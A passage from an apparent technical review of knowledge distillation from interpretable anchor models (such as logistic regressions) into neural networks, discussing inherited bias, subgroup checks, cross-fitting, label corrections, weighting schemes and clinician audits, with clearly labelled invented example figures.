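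Here p is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the teacher's representation of the background, and M measures how far apart the two groups lie in that representation. With p = 2, M = 20 and a test set that is half minority, a teacher whose data is 40% minority has an error of 2.2. A student whose cases are also 40% minority has an error of 1.0. If only 10% of the student's cases are minority, its error is 2.8, higher than the teacher's, and more teacher-labelled cases with the same 10% share would not help.

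Balancing the student's training data can also increase its error. When the minority group makes up 5% of the teacher's data, the student's error is 1.0 if the group also makes up 5% of the student's data, and about 5.1 if it makes up 50%. A possible explanation is that the teacher is least reliable on the group that was rare in its training data, so a balanced dataset gives the student more of the teacher's worst labels.

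Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the theory. Minorities made up between 0% and 5% of the original training data. Students gained more from balanced data when the teacher had also trained on balanced data. When the teacher had trained on the original data, students gained most from data with the same imbalance, and the gain shrank as the minority's share rose to half.

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing who belongs to the minority. After the first round of training, they retrain the student on the cases where it is most confident, with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the student's probability for the teacher's label and q is a number between 0 and 1. This loss penalizes strong disagreement with the teacher less than cross-entropy does. With q = 0.7, the loss for a label to which the student gives 1% is 1.4 instead of 4.6. Average accuracy improved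 in 67 of 70 comparisons. Where the teacher's data were imbalanced and the student's were not, part of the improvement came from leaving minority cases out of the retraining, because the student was seldom confident about them. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy still rose overall, by a relative 21% on a dataset of birds.

### What changes when people can read the teacher

Burns and colleagues call learning from a weak model a particularly hard case of correcting bias, because nobody knows in advance what the bias is. Known biases can be corrected with standard methods, such as giving more weight to the groups on which a model performs worst, or training against a simple model of a misleading cue.

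Some of a readable teacher's bias can be identified before training starts. In the myeloma regression, two patients of the same age and with the same LDH get the same probability, whatever their other 16 measurements are. As age increases, the predicted risk either only rises or only falls. A given increase in LDH changes the log-odds by the same amount at 50 as at 80. All of this follows from the formula, so no labelled cases are needed to find it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had to train another network on labelled examples to find out where their neural teacher was unreliable.

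Researchers can use the same list of omissions to decide which groups to count. If an anchor omits kidney function, they can compare the share of patients with kidney failure in the anchor's data and in the student's before training either model. They cannot tell how large each error is by reading the anchor, however, and any factor that nobody thought to record will be missing from both the list and the model.

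## Finding and limiting inherited errors

The basic check for inherited errors is to score three models against the same held-out true labels: the anchor, a student trained without it and a student trained with it. The difference between the two students' scores shows what the anchor contributed, and comparing their scores with the anchor's shows whether the complex model is worth having.

The anchored and unanchored students should differ only in the anchor. They need the same design, the same amount of tuning and several random starts each. If researchers set patients aside to fit the anchor, the unanchored student should train on those patients too. Otherwise the anchored student's gain could come from the extra data, as it could have in the myeloma study.

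### Three models on the same patients

The figures in this table are invented. An anchor that ignores kidney function guides a network, and 100 of the 1,000 test patients have kidney failure. Each figure is the share of patients that a model classifies correctly:

| Model (invented data) | All 1,000 patients | 900 without kidney failure | 100 with kidney failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 73.8% | 77% | 45% |
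| Network without the anchor | 73.6% | 74% | 70% |
| Network with the anchor | 76.6% | 79% | 55% |

Anchoring raises the network's overall accuracy by 3 points but lowers its accuracy for patients with kidney failure by 15 points. These patients make up a tenth of the test set, so this drop reduces overall accuracy by only 1.5 points.

How uncertain the 15-point loss is depends on how many patients only one of the two networks gets right. Suppose that in the kidney-failure group only the unanchored network is right for 20 patients, and only the anchored one for 5. The 95% interval for the loss then runs from about 6 to 24 points. If the group had only 20 patients in total, with the same proportions, the interval would run from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 36, and researchers could not tell whether the anchor helped or hurt. They should also choose the groups before they see the results,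 because if they test 20 groups that the anchor does not affect, on average one of the 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance.

Checking the anchor's predictions for the same 20 patients helps show whether it caused the loss. The anchor is wrong for 55% of this group, so if its errors were unrelated to the network's new mistakes, it would be wrong for about 11 of the 20. If it is wrong for 18 of them, the network probably inherited those mistakes.

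Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, found this pattern in real data. They distilled random forests (ensembles of decision trees) that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Distillation raised the student's accuracy by 3.10 points overall but lowered it by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 for Black women. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but accuracy on the ten hardest classes fell by 2.6 points. The researchers traced such losses to groups on which the teacher was confidently wrong. On the ordinary version of CIFAR-100, however, distillation helped the hardest classes as well.

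A test set that resembles the training data can make distillation look more helpful than it is on other data. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) reports the three-way comparison for models trained to resist misleading cues. On ordinary test data, distilled students beat students trained alone, but on text datasets where the cues mislead, the two differed by no more than one point on average. The teachers were at least as large as their students, so the size of the effect may differ for anchors.

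Reporting each group's error is also better than reporting only the gap between groups. Liu and colleagues show that when teacher and student represent the background in unrelated ways, balancing the student's data equalises its errors on the majority and the minority, however biased the teacher is. But balancing can also raise the error, so the student may do badly on both groups even when the gap is zero.

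### A bad teacher or a student that failed to learn

Two students trained only on an anchor's outputs can be equally inaccurate for opposite reasons. Suppose both have a true squared error of 0.045. The first has a squared mimicry error of 0.005, so the gap, which is true error minus mimicry error, is 0.040. This student has copied an inaccurate anchor well. The second has a mimicry error of 0.040 and a gap of 0.005, so it has failed to learn from a fairly accurate anchor.

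Hara and Hino recommend different remedies depending on the gap and the mimicry error. If the gap is large and the mimicry error is small, a larger student may help little, and the teacher needs improving. If the mimicry error is large and the gap is small, the student probably needs more capacity or a better design. A large mimicry error can be a good sign if the student also learns from true labels. A clearly negative gap means that the student has moved from the anchor towards the truth.

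Hara and Hino calculated the gap in a mathematical model where they knew the truth, but medical records show whether patients died, not what their risk was. The squared difference between a prediction and a yes-or-no outcome includes the randomness of the outcome, which adds 0.21 on average for patients with a 30% risk. This would be much larger than the gaps in the example. The randomness cancels when researchers compare two models' errors on the same patients, but not when they subtract the mimicry error, which is calculated without outcomes.

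A calculation that works with outcomes uses the student's departures from the anchor. With outcome y, anchor prediction g and student prediction h, compute on held-out patients

slope = average[(y − g)(h − g)] / average[(h − g)²]

A slope of 1 means the departures were about the right size overall. A slope below 1 means the student moved too far, for example by fitting noise. A slope above 1 means it should have moved further, which is a sign of inherited error. Suppose some patients have a true risk of 0.3, the anchor predicts 0.6 and a penalised student settles at 0.45. The student is 0.15 below the anchor and the outcomes average 0.30 below it, so the slope is 2. For a flexible student with plenty of data, the slope under a fixed penalty is 1 + α. The subgroup comparison is still necessary because the slope cannot reveal an error that the student copied exactly, since h − g is zero for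 those patients.

### Correcting the labels the student learns from

*Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) treats distillation as a problem of statistical estimation. Ideally, the student would learn from each case's true class probabilities p₀, but these are unknown, so it learns from the teacher's estimates p̂. The paper adapts two standard statistical methods for limiting the error that arises when a calculation depends on an estimated quantity.

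One method deals with overfitting. A flexible teacher may give its own training cases probabilities close to their recorded outcomes, even if its predictions for new cases are much less certain. A student trained on the same cases then learns from misleading soft labels. *Cross-fitting* prevents this:

1. Divide the training cases into equal parts, for example ten.
2. For each part, train a teacher on the other nine and use it to label the cases in that part.
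3. Train one student on all the labelled cases.

Each teacher labels only cases whose outcomes were not used to train it, and the student still uses all the data. The teacher's flexibility then no longer affects the researchers' bound on the student's error.

Cross-fitting would be useful even for a small anchor, which overfits little, because it saves data. The myeloma study reserved 122 patients for fitting its regression, which left a random error of up to about 8 percentage points. With ten-part cross-fitting on the 690 patients outside the test set, each regression would be fitted to 621 patients, and the random error would fall to at most about 3.5 points. People who expected to read one anchor would get ten slightly different ones, but comparing their weights would show how stable the anchor is.

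#### The correction term

Underfitting is the more usual fault of a simple anchor, and cross-fitting does not remove it. Dao and colleagues add a correction based on how far the true labels deviate from the teacher's probabilities. In their experiments the student outputs a score f_j for each class j as an estimate of the logarithm of its probability. Up to a constant that does not affect training, the corrected loss is

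½ Σ_j [f_j − ln p̂_j − γ_j(y_j − p̂_j)]²

where y_j is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, and γ_j sets the strength of the correction. With γ_j = 0 this is plain distillation. The full correction, γ_j = 1/p̂_j, comes from a first-order approximation. The teacher's error changes the loss roughly in proportion to p₀ − p̂, and although p₀ is unknown, y − p̂ has the same average.

In the earlier example, the true risk is 0.3 and the anchor predicts 0.6. The uncorrected target for the score is ln 0.6 = −0.51. The full correction makes it 0.16 for patients who died and −1.51 for those who survived. These targets average −1.01, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36. The correction therefore removes most of the anchor's error, and the rest comes from the approximation.

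The ordinary anchor penalty makes a weaker correction of the same kind. Its mixed label equals g + (y − g)/(1 + α), which on average removes a fraction 1/(1 + α) of the anchor's error.

The full correction adds noise from the true labels, and dividing by p̂ magnifies it. If the anchor gives a patient a 1% risk of death, the uncorrected target is −4.6. The correction subtracts 1 if the patient survives and adds 99 if the patient dies. When the 1% is accurate, the corrections average to zero, but a single death can disrupt training. The noise would average out with unlimited data, but an anchor is most useful when data are scarce.

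The remedy is to weaken the correction where it would be noisiest. For each case, Dao and colleagues choose the γ that minimises an estimate of the added noise plus c times the squared distance from the full correction. The solution is

γ = c / (p̂ · [c + (y − p̂)²])

Increasing c moves training from almost plain distillation to almost the full correction, and validation determines which value to use. With c = 0.1, a death in the 1% group adds about 9 to the target instead of 99.

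This introduces its own bias, because γ now depends on the outcome. It shrinks the correction for deaths far more than for survivals, so the two corrections no longer cancel when the anchor is right. In the 1% group with c = 0.1, the average target falls by 0.9, to a value that corresponds to a risk of about 0.4%. Calculating γ from p̂ alone avoids this bias but performed slightly worse in the researchers' tests. For rare outcomes, the student's calibration needs checking after such a correction.

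#### How well the methods worked

Dao and colleagues tested both methods with random forests on five tabular datasets, including credit records and the Adult income data. With a 500-tree teacher, which overfits easily, cross-fitting raised the student's AUC by up to 4 points over plain distillation. They then made a 100-tree teacher underfit by limiting the depth of its trees. The correction improved the student on all five datasets, with the largest gains where the trees were shallowest. On the income data, students of the shallowest teachers were more accurate than their teachers.

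On CIFAR-10, the two methods together raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points when the teacher overfitted. Most of the benefit came from cross-fitting. Accuracy was highest at intermediate values of c and dropped sharply above some threshold, as training became unstable.

The teachers made of shallow trees are the closest match to an anchor, because their form restricts them in a similar way. But these gains were measured against plain distillation, in which the student sees no true labels, so they do not show that the correction beats a well-chosen anchor penalty, which already uses the labels.

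### Choosing the anchor weight

The simplest way to choose α is to try several values and compare their log loss on held-out labels. The candidates should include zero because it can be the best value, as it was every time in reverse distillation. The best α shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the candidates for large datasets should also include very small values. A list such as 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 is more useful than whole numbers from 1 to 8.

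Validation requires no theory about the anchor's faults, but it selects for average performance. In the invented example, it would favour the anchored network despite the harm to patients with kidney failure. Researchers can add a rule that rejects any anchor weight at which the model performs clearly worse on a group chosen in advance than it would with no anchor. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) addresses a similar concern during training. It trains the teacher, the student or both with an objective that emphasises the worst-performing group, and measures how much average accuracy each version loses.

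#### Lowering the weight over time

The best weight shrinks as data accumulate, so it should be chosen again when more arrive. The weight can also be lowered during a single training run, so that the anchor guides the early steps and the true labels alone determine the final fit. Pretraining does this abruptly, dropping the weight to zero in one step. The result from reverse distillation supports letting the weight reach zero. As with pretraining, the student may still retain much of the anchor's error for groups with few labels.

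Some work on language models changes the weight in the opposite direction. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that a fixed mixture of true and soft labels outperforms either alone, and another of its methods gradually raises the weight on the soft labels. This is because soft labels show which of several next words would be acceptable. That reason does not apply to an anchor for a yes-or-no outcome, which has no such range of acceptable answers to convey.

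#### Different weights for different cases

A single weight gives the anchor the same influence whether or not it is reliable in a given case. Many methods therefore vary the weight with a model's confidence, but in different directions. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives more weight to the teacher where the teacher is confident, while *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* gives it less. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) moves the target towards the teacher only where the student is unsure, because forcing a student to match a teacher that confidently contradicts it can harm generalisation.

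None of these signals measures whether the anchor is right. *I-SDPO* acknowledges that its weighting cannot correct a confidently biased teacher. In medicine, a prediction near 50% may accurately state a patient's risk, while a regression that predicts 94% may be overconfident. True labels give more direct evidence of the anchor's reliability.

Lukasik and colleagues used held-out labels to set a separate weight w for each class, from 0 (true labels only) to 1 (teacher only). For the cases in a class, they average the teacher's probability for the correct class minus its mean probability for the other classes. That average becomes w, or zero if it is negative. The cases must be held out, because a flexible teacher gets nearly all its training cases right. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with accuracy on the ten worst classes in brackets:

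| Dataset | True labels only | One weight for all classes | A weight for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.31 (52.12) | 75.24 (54.65) | 75.43 (56.42) |
| CIFAR-100 with some classes made rare | 43.22 (2.33) | 45.39 (0.87) | 48.57 (4.20) |
| ImageNet | 76.38 (23.64) | 76.35 (22.02) | 76.57 (23.22) |

Separate weights improved on a single weight in all three rows, by both measures. On ImageNet, however, the ten worst classes still did slightly better without a teacher. Shuffling the weights among the classes of CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on the worst ten from 56.59% to 53.10%, so it matters which classes get which weights. Ignoring the teacher on the hardest tenth of the classes and keeping one weight for the rest gave 55.79%. The difference from 56.59% is within the variation between runs, so this crude rule may achieve most of the gain.

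But weights that depend on the true class would distort an anchor's probabilities. Suppose an anchor correctly gives every patient a 30% risk of death. By this rule, w is 0 for patients who died and 0.4 for those who survived, so their mixed labels are 1 and 0.12. These labels average 38%, although the anchor's prediction and the observed death rate are both 30%. For risk prediction, it is safer to define the groups by inputs known before the outcome, such as kidney function.

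Setting a separate weight for each input group requires enough labels in that group. At a true risk of 30%, the observed rate has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 25 patients and 2.3 with 400. With 25 patients, an anchor that is 10 points off is therefore hard to distinguish from one that is right. It makes sense to vary the weight only for a few groups where there is reason to distrust the anchor, which reading the anchor can reveal.

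### Turning the anchor's formula into tests

Each gap or oddity in a readable model suggests a test that researchers can write down before training:

| What a reader finds in the anchor | Test of the trained student |
|---|---|
| Kidney function is missing | Compare predicted and observed deaths at each level of kidney function |
| Age has one weight, so risk can only rise or only fall with age | Compare predicted and observed deaths in each age band |
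| Asthma lowers the predicted risk | Switch asthma on and off in otherwise unchanged records, and see which way the prediction moves |
| Missing measurements get the average value | Compare errors for patients with measured and filled-in values |

Running the same tests on the student trained without the anchor shows whether a fault came from the anchor or from the data. The asthma test checks the student's behaviour directly instead of comparing its predictions with outcomes from the same hospitals, because those outcomes would show the same misleading pattern.

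People can sometimes repair a fault before training. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents software for editing additive models, which represent the effect of each input as a separate curve. In its example, a model that predicts the risk of death from pneumonia gives patients over 100 a lower risk than patients 20 years younger, and the risk jumps between the ages of 86 and 87. A doctor can select the ages from 81 to 87 and replace the jump with a steady rise. The student then can't learn the implausible pattern from the edited anchor, but it may still learn it from the true labels, so the test is still needed after training.

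#### Clinicians as inspectors

In the most detailed trial of such inspection, experts found serious faults. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) derived 126 short rules for predicting death from the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients. One rule might select patients under 74 with a low score for consciousness. Fifteen clinicians, who took 41 minutes on average, judged whether patients who fit each rule had a higher or lower risk than the average patient, without seeing the death rates. The researchers then looked for the rules that the clinicians ranked most differently from the data.

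One disagreement exposed a coding error. Patients on breathing tubes could not respond to the test of consciousness, and the dataset recorded the lowest possible score for them. Their death rate was 19%, compared with 28% for patients without tubes who really had low scores. Another disagreement involved a blood oxygen measure that was missing for 54% of patients. The missing values had been replaced with the dataset's average, and some rules had thresholds just above that average, so those rules were partly detecting who had a breathing tube. The myeloma study also filled gaps with averages, so the same check would be worthwhile there.

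The clinicians were sometimes wrong. They underestimated the danger of high levels of urea nitrogen and bilirubin in the blood, and seem to have overestimated the effect of old age in otherwise stable patients. A disagreement with them is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault.

Removing the most disputed rules lowered the model's AUC on test patients from the original dataset but raised it on a revised version of the same patients' records and on new patients from the following four years. Keeping only the 53 rules for which clinicians' assessments best matched the data lowered the AUC again. Keeping the faulty rules would have given a higher score on an ordinary test set, so researchers need data from another time or place to judge whether an expert's correction helped.

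#### When seeing the formula does not help

Inspection is less reliable when people only look at a model's weights. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

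People who saw the weights of a two-input model were best at predicting its output. But in the first two experiments, when a model priced an apartment with an unusual combination of features, people who saw the model's weights corrected the price less than people who did not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them from the unusual combination. The difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

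Logistic regression is harder to inspect because its weights act on log-odds. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) reports a survey in which people used a model's weights to judge how its output would change. They were far worse at judging the size of a change, but only slightly worse at judging its direction, with logistic regression than with a version whose inputs act directly on the probability. Someone inspecting a logistic anchor should therefore look at both its weights and the changes in risk they produce for typical patients.

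These participants judged predictions or answered questions about outputs, whereas the clinicians audited a formula at their own pace. The contrast still favours asking structured questions over a general request to look for errors. To check an anchor, software could select patients with unusual combinations of inputs, including inputs that the anchor omits, and ask a clinician to estimate the risk before seeing either model's prediction.
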